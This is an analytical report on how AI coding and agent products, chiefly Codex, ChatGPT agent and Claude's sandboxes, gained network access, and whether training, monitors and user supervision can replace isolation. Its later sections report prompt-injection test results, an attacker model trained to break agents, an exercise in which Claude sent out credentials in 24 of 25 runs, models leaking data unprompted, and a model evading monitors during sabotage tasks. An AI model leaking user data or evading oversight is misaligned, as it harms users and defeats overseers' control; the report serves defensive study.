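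In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* described four levels of network access. "None" blocked the session's own network access, and "Full" allowed any domain. "Trusted", the default, allowed package sources, GitHub and cloud companies' developer tools. "Custom" let the user write a list, with or without the default domains. By November, Anthropic had reduced the levels to None, Limited and Full. New environments started at Limited with package managers allowed, so default access had changed little.

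By default, Claude can install a newer library partway through a repair, but Codex can't.

Claude Code's default list is also much longer than the one for file creation. In November 2026 it had more than 130 entries, including several code-hosting sites and Docker's registries of ready-made containers. Some entries are wildcards that cover all subdomains of large cloud services, which rent storage and servers to the public. The checkbox for this list is labeled "Allow package managers", which gives developers little idea of how broad the list is. A company with confidential code would be safer clearing the checkbox and entering only the domains its project uses.

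Anthropic restricts what a session can do on GitHub, which an ordinary allowlist can't do because it checks only the destination. A separate proxy handles all GitHub operations and keeps the developer's real login outside the sandbox. As of November 2026, it allowed GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session and blocked archive downloads of any other repository, even a public one. Code could still read individual public files through another GitHub address on the default allowlist.

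In July 2026, the proxy let Claude push changes only to the session's current working branch, a separate line of development within the repository. By November, it still blocked Claude from deleting branches but no longer limited which ones Claude could update. Anthropic told developers to set that restriction on GitHub instead. If a developer at the payroll company hadn't done so, Claude could change the main code before anyone had reviewed the work.

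Developers can write a script that installs software before Claude starts, but the environment's network level also applies to the script. At None, the script's downloads fail, whereas a Codex setup script always has full network access. Anthropic's rule prevents a tampered installer from getting more access than the environment allows, but it also means developers can't download libraries during setup and then run Claude offline under the same setting.

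In July 2026, Anthropic warned developers not to put passwords or keys in an environment, because it had no dedicated store for them and anyone using the environment could read its variables. By November, Anthropic had added "network secrets". A proxy attaches the stored key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so Claude can use a service without seeing the key. Codex instead deletes stored secrets before the agent phase.

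Adding a network secret also widens access, because a session can contact the sites listed for that secret even if its network level would otherwise block them. Claude never sees the key, but planted instructions might still lead it to misuse the service the key opens. For example, if the developer stores a key for the payroll database, Claude could delete records.

Anthropic says in its November 2026 description of security in cloud sessions that Claude Code can still communicate with the company's API when network access is set to None, and that this "may allow data to exit" the sandbox. On its help page for file creation, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that turning off the network removes the risk of data leaving the sandbox.

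Companies also have less central control over Claude Code on the web than over file creation. An owner can create a shared environment with a strict allowlist, but as of November 2026 could not apply a single allowlist to all members' personal environments.

### How package installation differs in ChatGPT

The main evidence that ChatGPT's sandbox can also install packages comes from Willison's tests in January 2026. He asked ChatGPT to install something fun from npm, then read the command log, which the model can't make up the way it could a description of its work. The log showed that npm added 41 packages in two seconds. He confirmed that the new abilities also worked in a free account.

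Willison noticed the change in January but thought it had happened in the previous few months. In September 2025 he had described the tool as having no internet access, so OpenAI probably connected its package managers some time that autumn or winter.

The two companies give package managers access in different ways. In Claude's container, pip downloads packages directly from PyPI through a proxy that allows the address. In ChatGPT's container, according to the settings that Willison had the model list, pip and npm download packages from a server inside OpenAI's network. Ordinary web requests from code still fail there, so a program can't contact PyPI, npm or GitHub directly.

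Both designs can supply the manager's missing forecasting library, but the risks differ if the library is malicious or the spreadsheet contains planted instructions. A program in Claude's container can contact public sites where an attacker may also have an account. A program in ChatGPT's container can contact only OpenAI's package server, and the account name in its settings, "reader", suggests that it can fetch packages but not upload anything. OpenAI's design therefore avoids much of the problem with approved domains that Rehberger exposed.

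It doesn't necessarily make the packages safer. Willison calls the package servers "curated" but doesn't say what OpenAI leaves out, and their addresses refer to the public PyPI and npm collections. A tampered library that OpenAI hasn't excluded could still make the forecast wrong.

The drawback of OpenAI's design is that a package server supplies only packages, so code can't copy a project from GitHub or read live exchange rates. Willison describes no setting for adding a company's own sites. OpenAI also has to provide a package source for every programming language it wants to support. The settings Willison saw already mentioned sources for Rust and Docker, although neither was installed.

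ChatGPT partly made up for this with its separate download tool. When Willison asked about air quality in Los Angeles over twenty years, the model found an Excel file of statistics for American cities, saved it to the container and analysed it with Python. The manager could get the official inflation table the same way, so ChatGPT could provide both the library and the data for this task without giving its code general network access.

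## Evidence that user demand and competition drove the changes

By January 2026, code in Codex, ChatGPT agent, Claude and ordinary ChatGPT could all use the network in some way, although code in ordinary ChatGPT had previously been offline for more than two years. Even if users wanted network access and rivals already offered it, neither fact necessarily caused the change. Demand was a cause only if the companies acted on users' requests for access, and competition was a cause only if OpenAI or Anthropic responded to rivals that had offered it first.

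The companies' statements are the most direct evidence of motive, but a company would rather say it listened to customers than say it copied a rival. Users' posts show what some people wanted, but not whether the companies acted on it. Dates can only rule out causes that came too late.

### What the companies said

OpenAI cited user demand as early as March 2023, when it announced ChatGPT plugins. "Users have been asking for plugins since we launched ChatGPT," it wrote, adding that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas. In the same announcement, OpenAI kept Code Interpreter behind a firewall, so it was able to act on requests for outside access without connecting the code to the internet.

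The evidence about Codex is more direct. Josh Ma, a member of the Codex team who had led work on the computing platform, gave an interview for Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex* on 16 May 2025, the day Codex launched. He said OpenAI cut off the internet while the agent ran because it didn't yet fully understand what an agent would do when free to act in its own environment. Safety tests had gone well, he said, and the model had resisted some attempts to make it leak data, but many risks remained. He said he would love to allow limited access to certain domains or repositories.

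Later in the interview, a host asked what Codex still needed before OpenAI would stop calling it a research preview. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, mentioned image inputs, a better interface and "a little bit more access to the world". He said a lot of people had requested some form of network access.

Embiricos said this on launch day, so most of those requests must have come from people who had used Codex before the public could. OpenAI had been working with a small group of outside testers, including the networking company Cisco and the software companies Temporal and Superhuman, and its own engineers used Codex for routine work. Embiricos didn't say which of them had asked. OpenAI therefore knew of the demand before it released the product, and Ma's remark shows that the team already hoped to meet it, though the launch announcement mentioned neither.

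OpenAI made the change 18 days later. In his post that day, which Willison reproduced, Sam Altman mentioned "complex tradeoffs" but neither users' requests nor rivals. OpenAI wrote that Codex could now "install dependencies, upgrade packages, run tests that need external resources, and more", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*. This list explains what the feature is useful for, but not whether anyone had asked for it.

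In its September 2025 safety document for GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI gave user demand as a reason for the change, writing that users had told it they wanted to choose their own level of access. OpenAI probably didn't invent this reason afterward, because Embiricos had said much the same thing before the change.

Anthropic did not mention user requests or rivals when it announced Claude's file creation in September 2025. It wrote that over the past year it had seen Claude move "from answering questions to completing entire projects", and that it now wanted to make that power more accessible. Engadget's *Claude can now edit and create files, including Excel spreadsheets* repeated this explanation and added no other motive.

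Anthropic came closest to giving a reason for the network connection on the feature's help page, where it wrote, as of May 2026, that Claude was "most powerful with network access enabled" because it could install packages, pull in real-time data and interact with web services. This shows that Anthropic thought the connection was useful, but it is weak evidence of user demand. A company can see a feature's use before any customer does, and this later version of the page may not reflect Anthropic's thinking in September 2025. Pulling in real-time data and interacting with web services also require access to more than the default list of package sites.

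### What users asked for

Since Code Interpreter's first year, people had been asking for more than its offline sandbox offered. In *Add gitpython and downloadable models to Code Interpreter?*, the user who complained about the broken language libraries also wanted a library for reading a software project's change history. A user in another forum thread, *Feedback*, quoted OpenAI's remark about the offline tradeoff and asked for Code Interpreter to work with other plugins.

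The requests continued as OpenAI added the sandbox to more products. In *Code Interpreter Libraries*, a developer using OpenAI's Assistants API, which let outside software run code in the sandbox, found it useful but "just missing one or two things here and there". The developer could also "see many reasons" why OpenAI might not let users install libraries. When ChatGPT's Canvas editor gained a button for running code, a user in *For the new Canvas Run command* found it "somewhat discouraging" that there was no way to install libraries.

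These complaints are mild, and most are about missing libraries, not internet access. OpenAI could have met many of them by preinstalling more software. In 2023 it even made software harder to add. Willison told Latent Space that he was "heartbroken" when ChatGPT stopped accepting the packages he uploaded. OpenAI knew users wanted more software in the sandbox, but for about two years that demand wasn't enough to make it give the code internet access.

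Users complained more sharply about Codex. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a forum thread that ran into early June 2025, one user reported that Codex couldn't install a project's libraries and so couldn't test the code it had just changed. Codex output a message that it would try running the tests anyway. Another user wanted Codex to run a project's tests and fix whatever failed, and asked whether this was possible. A third said that none of their JavaScript projects had worked.

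Toward the end of the thread, someone wrote, "We just enabled user-configurable network access. Curious if that helps you folks." The "we" and a link to OpenAI's changelog suggest that the writer worked at OpenAI. If so, at least one employee saw the new option as an answer to these complaints. The post connects the feature with a particular group of dissatisfied users, but it doesn't show that the thread caused the change, since Ma had already described the plan.

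The thread also shows that many of them didn't need the internet while the model was working. Other participants explained that dependencies belonged in the setup script, which had a connection. One used the script to install a video game engine and posted the log as proof. Ma had expected people to use setup scripts perhaps 95% of the time to install dependencies. Some users hadn't found the script, which was in an advanced settings menu. Others found it but still got errors, in one case because a library tried to download something else after the connection had closed. Clearer instructions or a better setup phase would have helped nearly all of these people without giving the agent internet access.

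A setup script can't meet every need for internet access. In *Codex unable to find the repo*, a user gave Codex the number of a bug report on GitHub, but it couldn't open the page, which the user called "really disappointing." In *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, another user let Codex choose the Python packages for each new feature and explained that nobody could know beforehand which ones it would pick. McKay, in *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*, pointed to scripts that have to contact a staging server, a private copy of a website where a company tests changes. He also wrote that developers had been requesting internet access.

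The payroll company's developer could run into all of these. She can install the libraries she knows about in advance, but not one that Codex chooses twenty minutes into the task. Requests of this kind are the real evidence that users wanted a connection during the agent phase.

They are not evidence of demand for the whole internet. GitHub and the Python package sites are on OpenAI's ready-made list, and a company can add its own staging server. The user who let Codex choose its packages had turned on unrestricted access, but when some installations failed, Codex recommended allowing just two domains, both for Python's package repository. A few people wanted broader access. In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user complained that Codex could reach only common package sites even with full access turned on, and asked OpenAI to be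 open about the limit. The user described turning on access by setting an environment variable, which may not be the method OpenAI intended.

The angriest posts date from late June 2025, after the internet controls had disappeared from the settings. One user in *Codex missing internet access controls* had last seen them on 24 June. Another said "loads of my workflows are broken now". A subscriber to the expensive Pro plan wrote that Codex was "pretty useless" to him without internet access. OpenAI had decided to offer internet access three weeks earlier, so these complaints can't have caused that decision. They do show that some customers had quickly come to rely on the option, and they would have given OpenAI a reason to keep it.

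Forum posts are a poor sample of customers. People whose tasks run well offline have no reason to post about it, and companies that want network access blocked are more likely to tell a sales representative. The posts show that some users wanted network access and what they wanted it for, but not what share of users wanted it.

### Rivals that offered a connection

At least one outside company offered ChatGPT users a connected sandbox within weeks of Code Interpreter's general release. *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023), published on 1 August 2023, announced a plugin from E2B, which rented out sandboxes for AI agents. Tizkova compared it to the official code interpreter "but on steroids". ChatGPT could use it to run any terminal command in a Linux environment on E2B's servers, with internet access and support for about ten programming languages. E2B was looking for beta testers and hoped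 to put the plugin in ChatGPT's store soon.

OpenAI had promoted plugins as a safer way to connect the model to external systems because each offered it a limited set of functions. That limit provides little protection when one of the functions can run any command on an internet-connected computer. A ChatGPT user who installed E2B's plugin could have had both OpenAI's offline sandbox and E2B's connected one.

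Developers could also use open-source imitations of OpenAI's tool. Socket's catalogue page for one of them, *Code Interpreter API*, advertises internet access and automatic installation of Python packages. The page is undated, but such imitations appeared soon after OpenAI's March 2023 demonstration. By July, Latent Space judged that they had "mostly flopped" because OpenAI's model was much better at writing code and correcting its own mistakes. Latent Space also put OpenAI far ahead of Google. Competitors with weaker models were therefore not much of a threat to OpenAI, even if they offered network access.

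In September 2025, just over two years after E2B's announcement, Willison found that OpenAI's Code Interpreter was still offline. This suggests that competition alone was not enough to make OpenAI connect it.

That delay is evidence against the competitive explanation, but weaker evidence than it seems. E2B's plugin ran inside ChatGPT, so its users had to be ChatGPT customers. The open-source tool needed a key for OpenAI's API, so its users paid OpenAI too. Neither gave people much reason to leave OpenAI. They may even have reduced the pressure on OpenAI to add network access, since users who badly wanted it could get it while another company took the risk.

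By 2025, OpenAI had rivals that could take its customers. Latent Space wrote that Codex looked very similar on the surface to Devin, Cognition's agent, which also works on software projects by itself. One of the hosts had given Codex and several competitors the same website request, and named Devin and Factory as alternatives. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview recorded after the launch, the investor Sonya Huang named two more, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Jules.

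### Checking the competitive explanation against 2025

If competition forced the changes, OpenAI and Anthropic should have loosened their limits on network access soon after a competitor did, and in a similar way. Someone inside the companies might also have said that competition was the reason.

When Codex launched on 16 May, Ma described limited access to chosen domains. OpenAI released an internet option that more or less matched his description 18 days later, on 3 June, so the idea cannot have come from a product that appeared between those dates. A rival's release in those weeks might have made the team hurry, but a public launch would also have done that by bringing in thousands of new users with failing installations.

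An older competitor such as Devin could have influenced the plan itself. Judging that would require knowing what network access Devin had before May 2025 and whether OpenAI's testers compared it with Codex's. The Latent Space host did compare Codex with Devin and Factory, but on how much human feedback each one needed. The same information would settle the question for Codex's competitors Jules, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the background agents of the code editor Cursor, and for Manus, a general-purpose agent closer to ChatGPT agent. The fact that these products also write software doesn't show that any of them had the network access OpenAI lacked.

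However, for at least one customer, OpenAI was ahead on network access rather than catching up. In the thread about the missing controls, this user called internet access a "killer feature" and "the only reason I use Codex over other solutions". This is a single post by an annoyed user, who didn't say which other products they had tried.

Anthropic released Claude's file creation less than eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, but probably not to match its network access, because the two products had nearly opposite limits on what code could download. Anthropic had also been running a hosted sandbox for developers since May, so it had probably started work on file creation before ChatGPT agent came out.

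The most suggestive case is package installation. Claude's users could install packages with pip and npm from September 2025, and by January 2026 Willison had found that ChatGPT's container supported both programs too. OpenAI had left ChatGPT's sandbox offline for more than two years, but offered a matching feature within about four months of Claude's.

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the competition explanation very well. A company that adds a feature to keep customers from switching normally tells them about it, but Willison could find no announcement. He attributed this to OpenAI's habit of neglecting its release notes, so the lack of an announcement may mean little. Codex also needed package installation, and OpenAI may have reused work it had already done.

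Default settings are evidence against competition as a driver of the changes. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code on the web, a direct rival to Codex that allowed package downloads by default. Seven months later, in May 2026, OpenAI still kept Codex's agent phase offline by default, so competition had not changed the setting that affects the most users.

Huang asked the Codex team how Codex compared with Claude Code and Jules, and what OpenAI would win on. Embiricos said developers would want both agents that worked on the user's computer and agents that had their own computers. Hanson Wang, a researcher who had helped train the model, talked about ChatGPT's memory, its connectors, and its browsing tools, Operator and deep research. Neither mentioned network access for code, although the question gave them an easy opportunity to talk about rivals' features.

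Wang's answer suggests a different way in which competition mattered. He thought OpenAI's advantage lay in joining its coding agent to an assistant that already had information from the user's other tools. Embiricos added that Operator had a web browser and Codex had a terminal, while a human colleague has both. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, also had both. Competition may therefore have encouraged OpenAI to build an assistant with many connections, even if nobody was competing over what the sandbox could download. But both men were describing the future of Codex and ChatGPT in general, so their remarks are indirect evidence of why OpenAI built ChatGPT agent.

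The lack of any admission from either company proves little. Executives seldom tell customers that a rival made them accept a security risk.

### Explanations that fit the dates better

Users had wanted more software in the sandbox since 2023, and that demand had hardly changed, so it can't by itself explain a change in 2025. The length and kind of work the products did had changed by then.

Code Interpreter mostly answered questions about a file the user had uploaded. If it lacked a library, the user was present and could try something else. Codex worked by itself for up to half an hour. Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that people find it fairly difficult to describe half an hour's work in advance, because they may not know exactly what they want. They are no more likely to know which libraries the work will require. Embiricos also said that the agent used a project's tests to check its work.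 If a dependency was missing, the agent might be unable to run those tests and find its mistakes.

A failure partway through a task is therefore worse when the user has delegated the task and walked away. This also explains why users complained much more angrily about Codex than about Code Interpreter. Demand grew because the product had changed, so it makes little sense to treat the two as competing causes.

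Anthropic's remark about moving from answers to entire projects fits this account, and so does the order of events. Codex, ChatGPT agent and Claude's file creation were all meant to deliver finished work, and all had network access before ordinary ChatGPT did. However, deep research spent a long time on each report in February 2025 with its Python offline, and the model collected data with its browser instead. Anthropic also kept its hosted tool for developers offline. Longer tasks seem to create pressure for network access only when the code itself needs something from outside and the user has no other convenient way to supply it.

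Better resistance to attack is a less convincing explanation, at least for Codex. Ma was pleased with the safety tests on 16 May, but OpenAI still cut off the network. It released the option of network access less than three weeks later, and the updates that SiliconANGLE listed on 3 June didn't include a new model. Resistance to prompt injection can hardly have improved much between those dates, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI acted in June rather than May. It may still have been a condition for the change, since any connection would have been hard to defend if the model had failed those tests.

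Business customers wanted control. Anthropic made file creation generally available on 21 October 2025 "with network and egress controls", and it addressed its advice on opening the network in stages to organizations. Business customers were also the last to get some of the looser settings. OpenAI offered the Codex option to individuals and small teams before Enterprise customers, and Anthropic left the network off for new Enterprise organizations. If large customers had been pressing for access, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have served them first. Their influence is easier to see in the limits on network access than in its expansion. Still, letting administrators turn off network access makes a connected product easier to sell to companies that don't want the connection.

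OpenAI might have opened the network without much prompting. In 2023 it called the offline sandbox an "initial" tradeoff. Ma said the team wanted to give people and agents as much access as safety and security allowed, and he described the block on Codex as a conservative place to start. If so, the requests determined the timing and design of a change OpenAI already intended to make. This is plausible because the domain presets and the separate setting for each environment closely match what Ma and the forum users wanted.

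The evidence is much stronger for Codex than for ChatGPT agent or Claude's file creation. OpenAI's staff described the demand before the change, users described the failures in detail, and OpenAI later cited the demand as its reason. For the other two products, the motive must be inferred from their purpose and timing.

| Product | Documented reason for network access | Inferred reason | Strength of the evidence |
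|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud tasks | Users asked for it and wanted to choose the level of access; tasks needed packages and outside resources | Longer tasks made missing software more costly; rival coding agents may have added urgency | Strong for demand; weak for competition |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI appears to have given none for the terminal's downloads in particular | One assistant needed the tools to finish a whole task; OpenAI saw its range of tools as an advantage over rivals | Moderate for the move to whole tasks; weak for demand and competition |
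| Claude's file creation | Claude could install packages and obtain what it needed to make files | Anthropic wanted Claude to complete projects; it may also have wanted to keep up with ChatGPT | Moderate for usefulness; weak for demand and competition |

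## Whether training, warnings and supervision can replace isolation

OpenAI connected Codex to the internet partly because users asked for it. To make internet access safe, OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to ignore planted instructions, run monitors to catch attacks that get past the model, and warn users so that they can decide whether to accept the risk and watch the work. By this reasoning, a provider can loosen network isolation if these protections together stop nearly everything that isolation used to stop.

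There is a good case for relying on training, warnings and supervision, because training also helps with problems that a firewall around the code never addressed, namely wrong answers, unsafe code, and risks in browsers and connectors. Whether these measures can replace the firewall depends on how often the model, the monitors and the user all fail to stop the same attack.

### What OpenAI tested in 2025

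OpenAI built a set of prompt injections for coding tasks to test how often its Codex models ignored them. For example, some tried to make the model abandon its task, and others told it to do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex had each ignored the injections 98% of the time.

Attacks like the second are easy to grade because the tester only has to look for the word, but they steal nothing from the user. In the same document, OpenAI listed data theft first among the harms of prompt injection, yet neither of its examples involves theft. The set may have contained other attacks, but a company that wants to keep its payroll program secret can't tell from the score whether OpenAI tested for theft.

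OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent, published two months earlier, are more useful because they report data theft separately. The table compares how often the agent resisted with the rates for two versions of Operator, one based on GPT-4o and the other on o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions and attempted theft, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
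| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the model would have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

OpenAI tested the text browser on synthetic examples and the visual browser on scenarios from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for weaknesses. With the visual browser, the agent did slightly worse on irrelevant instructions and much worse on theft. It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data it already had, such as a salary spreadsheet the finance manager had uploaded, and 67% of attempts to make it fetch data from elsewhere, such as a password reset code in the manager's email. The older o3 version of Operator resisted both kinds of theft better than the new product did.

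OpenAI doesn't explain why the agent was worse at resisting attempts to steal data. One possible reason is that typing a user's information into websites is a normal part of the agent's job, so a request to do it looks less suspicious than a request to print a strange word.

These scores cover only the model's own behaviour, because OpenAI tested it without the product's other defences, such as monitors and limits on the terminal. The finished product should therefore have stopped more than 67% of thefts. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for the whole system or the number of cases behind each percentage.

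### Stronger models and stronger attacks

By July 2026, OpenAI had a new family of models, which it described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The flagship is Sol, and the two cheaper models are Terra and Luna. OpenAI tested them and several earlier models with known attacks delivered through connectors. It also used stronger attacks, in much the same format, delivered through web search and function-calling (a way for models to use outside software).

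| Model | Resisted attacks through connectors | Resisted stronger attacks through search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The models improved quickly, but a high score may mean either that a model is robust or that the attacks are old. GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack in the first test, but three in ten attacks succeeded against it in the second.

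*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI produced better attacks by training a model to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded the model, GPT-Red, for successful attacks, and rewarded the defending models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new approaches.

To test GPT-Red in an unfamiliar setting, OpenAI recreated an earlier challenge in which human testers had tried prompt-injection attacks on GPT-5.1. The human testers had found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. Human testing had therefore missed most of the scenarios in which GPT-5.1 was vulnerable.

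GPT-Red also worked against agents in use. It got an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI then reported the weaknesses and began testing new safeguards. In ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red attacked a Codex agent of the kind that runs on a user's own machine. The agent used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI told GPT-5.5 to attack.

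OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reported that the training left the model's other abilities intact and did not make it refuse more legitimate requests. This is an advantage over isolation, which always restricts what the user can do.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks in outside content still succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI's much lower figure for Sol, 0.05%, is for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's standing instructions. The higher rates apply to a doctored spreadsheet, because it is outside content.

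The newest results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra's resistance to attacks in outside content at 99.79%, compared with 96.23% for Sol, so Astra's failure rate was about one eighteenth of Sol's. By then, OpenAI had retired its connector and search tests because recent models did too well on them.

OpenAI had trained Astra against similar automated attackers, so that score could partly reflect practice. The security-testing company Gray Swan provided a check with 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. They covered coding, tool use and computer use, and their aims included data theft, data destruction and unauthorized payments. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. The improvement therefore carried over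 to attacks from outside OpenAI, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

### What a 98% score means after fifty attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. Suppose the model ignores each attack with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it ignores all *n* attacks is *p*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

At the Codex score of 98%, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and 35 attempts are enough for better than even odds. At Astra's 99.79%, the chance after 50 attempts is about 10%, and reaching even odds takes about 330 attempts.

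The fifty attempts are attacks, so a manager who makes fifty forecasts from the company's own spreadsheets may never encounter one. The figures are worse for the provider, because an attacker who plants instructions in a popular software package may reach thousands of agents and need only one of them to obey.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If an attacker sends the same text fifty times, the model will probably respond in much the same way each time, so the repeats add less than the formula implies. If the attacker can see why an attempt failed and improve the next one, later attempts may add more than the formula implies.

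Anthropic's published figures allow a rough check of the formula. On another Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting between attempts. If the attempts had been independent, a single-attempt rate of 0.1% would have produced at least one success within 100 attempts 9.5% of the time. The observed rate may be lower because most successes came from a few scenarios where the model was vulnerable, while extra attempts hardly helped in the others. Rounding could also explain the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give nearly 6%.

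Attack success rates in tests may also differ from those in real use. Tests average over a fixed set of attacks, so they can understate the risk from a thief who picks the best attack available, including one devised after the test was made. They can also overstate the risk, because a thief who plants text in a web page often can't see how the agent reacted, and other safeguards may stop an attack that succeeds against the model. TechRepublic pointed out that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

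Network isolation fails differently from training. If the sandbox can't reach the attacker's server, repeating the attack doesn't help. But once someone finds a hole in the isolation, attacks through it may succeed every time until an engineer closes it, as happened with the approved domain in Claude Cowork. Better training makes each attack less likely to succeed, but repeated attempts can still get through. That is a strong reason to keep a sound network limit when losing the data would do serious harm, even with a model as resistant as Astra.

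### Whether monitors catch the rest

Supporters of layered protection can reply that the model doesn't have to stop every attack alone. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's auto mode, which approves safer actions automatically, catches about 83% of "overeager behaviors", in which the model goes beyond what the user wanted. If the model ignored 98% of prompt injections and a monitor caught 83% of the rest, only 0.34% would get past both. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts would then drop from 64% to about 16%.

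That is a large reduction, but it assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the model's. A planted instruction that looks like ordinary work may get past both. Anthropic warns that once an agent has sent data out this way, the log may show only a successful, authorized request. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the model reads it, even though this slows the product down and doesn't catch everything.

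In September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions outside what the user or OpenAI intended, to all customer use of Astra that involves tools. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors read, revealed less than Sol's. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. But the model that resists attacks best is also harder to monitor, so improving one protection doesn't guarantee that the others will remain as effective.

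Some leaks involve no attacker. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and recorded a data-exfiltration rate of 14.1% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra. It then gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. OpenAI had made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe normal use, but they do show that models can leak data without planted instructions. A high score against planted instructions doesn't measure this kind of leak. A network limit can help to stop it too, at least when the data leaves through code.

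### Asking users to watch

The last protection is the user. Willison objected that Anthropic's advice to monitor Claude during file creation passed the problem to its customers. His own approach was to be careful with any data he very much didn't want leaked if there was even a slight chance that malicious instructions could get in.

The best defence of Anthropic's advice is that the user knows things nobody else does. Only the manager knows that the forecast doesn't require opening last year's disciplinary letters, or that the salaries, unlike the inflation figures, are confidential. OpenAI made a related point about Codex, writing that users understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves.

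But it is easier for users to accept a risk than to watch for it. People give work to Codex so that they can do something else for half an hour, and a program can send out a file in a moment. Even a user who stays may see only a summary of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was important for users to supervise GPT-5.6 as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks, but users are least likely to watch those from start to finish.

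Permission prompts make supervision more manageable because the agent stops and waits for an answer. On users' own machines, Anthropic's Claude Code at first had to ask before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Anthropic concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and that this had begun within weeks.

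The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that conclusion by itself, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful requests users approved, which would be a better measure. It found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, which requires enough skill and attention to notice. A manager using Claude to make a spreadsheet may be unable to read the commands and have no reason to try.

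Confirmation prompts also depend on the model recognizing when to ask. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, Sol asked for confirmation in 98% of the financial transactions that required it, 99% of high-stakes messages and 93% of general cases. These are good rates, but they don't measure whether the user reads the request.

An attacker can trick a user into giving the model harmful instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher got an unsuspecting employee to give Claude Code a prompt with a harmful request among ordinary-looking instructions. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out private credentials in 24 of those runs. Training could do little to prevent this, because the instructions came from the user. According to Anthropic, the only defence that works in such a case is the environment, which can keep the credentials out of reach and block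 the outgoing request.

A company can avoid relying on each employee's judgement by having an administrator set limits that employees can't override. Anthropic recommends this for products such as Cowork, whose users often can't judge a technical command. It wrote that administrators should set an "absolute and always-on" boundary when approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks.

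Limits that an administrator sets and users cannot dismiss are a good answer to Willison for companies with a competent administrator. They do nothing for someone with a personal subscription, who has to be user, administrator and security department. Relying on them also concedes most of the original point, because such limits are a form of isolation with exceptions chosen by a specialist.

### The return of fixed limits

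Anthropic drew this lesson from Claude Code's permission prompts. It added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and change those in the project, but denies network access by default. The agent can mostly work within those limits without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

That figure measures interruptions, not prevented attacks, but it shows that a network limit can improve supervision as well as reduce the need for it. A user who used to see a hundred prompts in a week would now see sixteen, and could have time to read them. Anthropic says more generally that a tight perimeter lets a company relax its oversight. If a provider instead loosens the perimeter and relies on oversight to compensate, the user has to watch more closely as the agent does more.

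Isolation can also hamper monitoring. Cowork runs its code in a sealed virtual machine on the user's computer, and companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export records of what happened, but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

OpenAI brought back fixed limits for ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with the optional Lockdown Mode. OpenAI wrote that the mode disables risky features "deterministically", so the block doesn't depend on how the model responds to an attack. For example, code in the Canvas editor can't use the network. OpenAI turned a feature off completely where it couldn't strongly guarantee that the feature wouldn't leak data.

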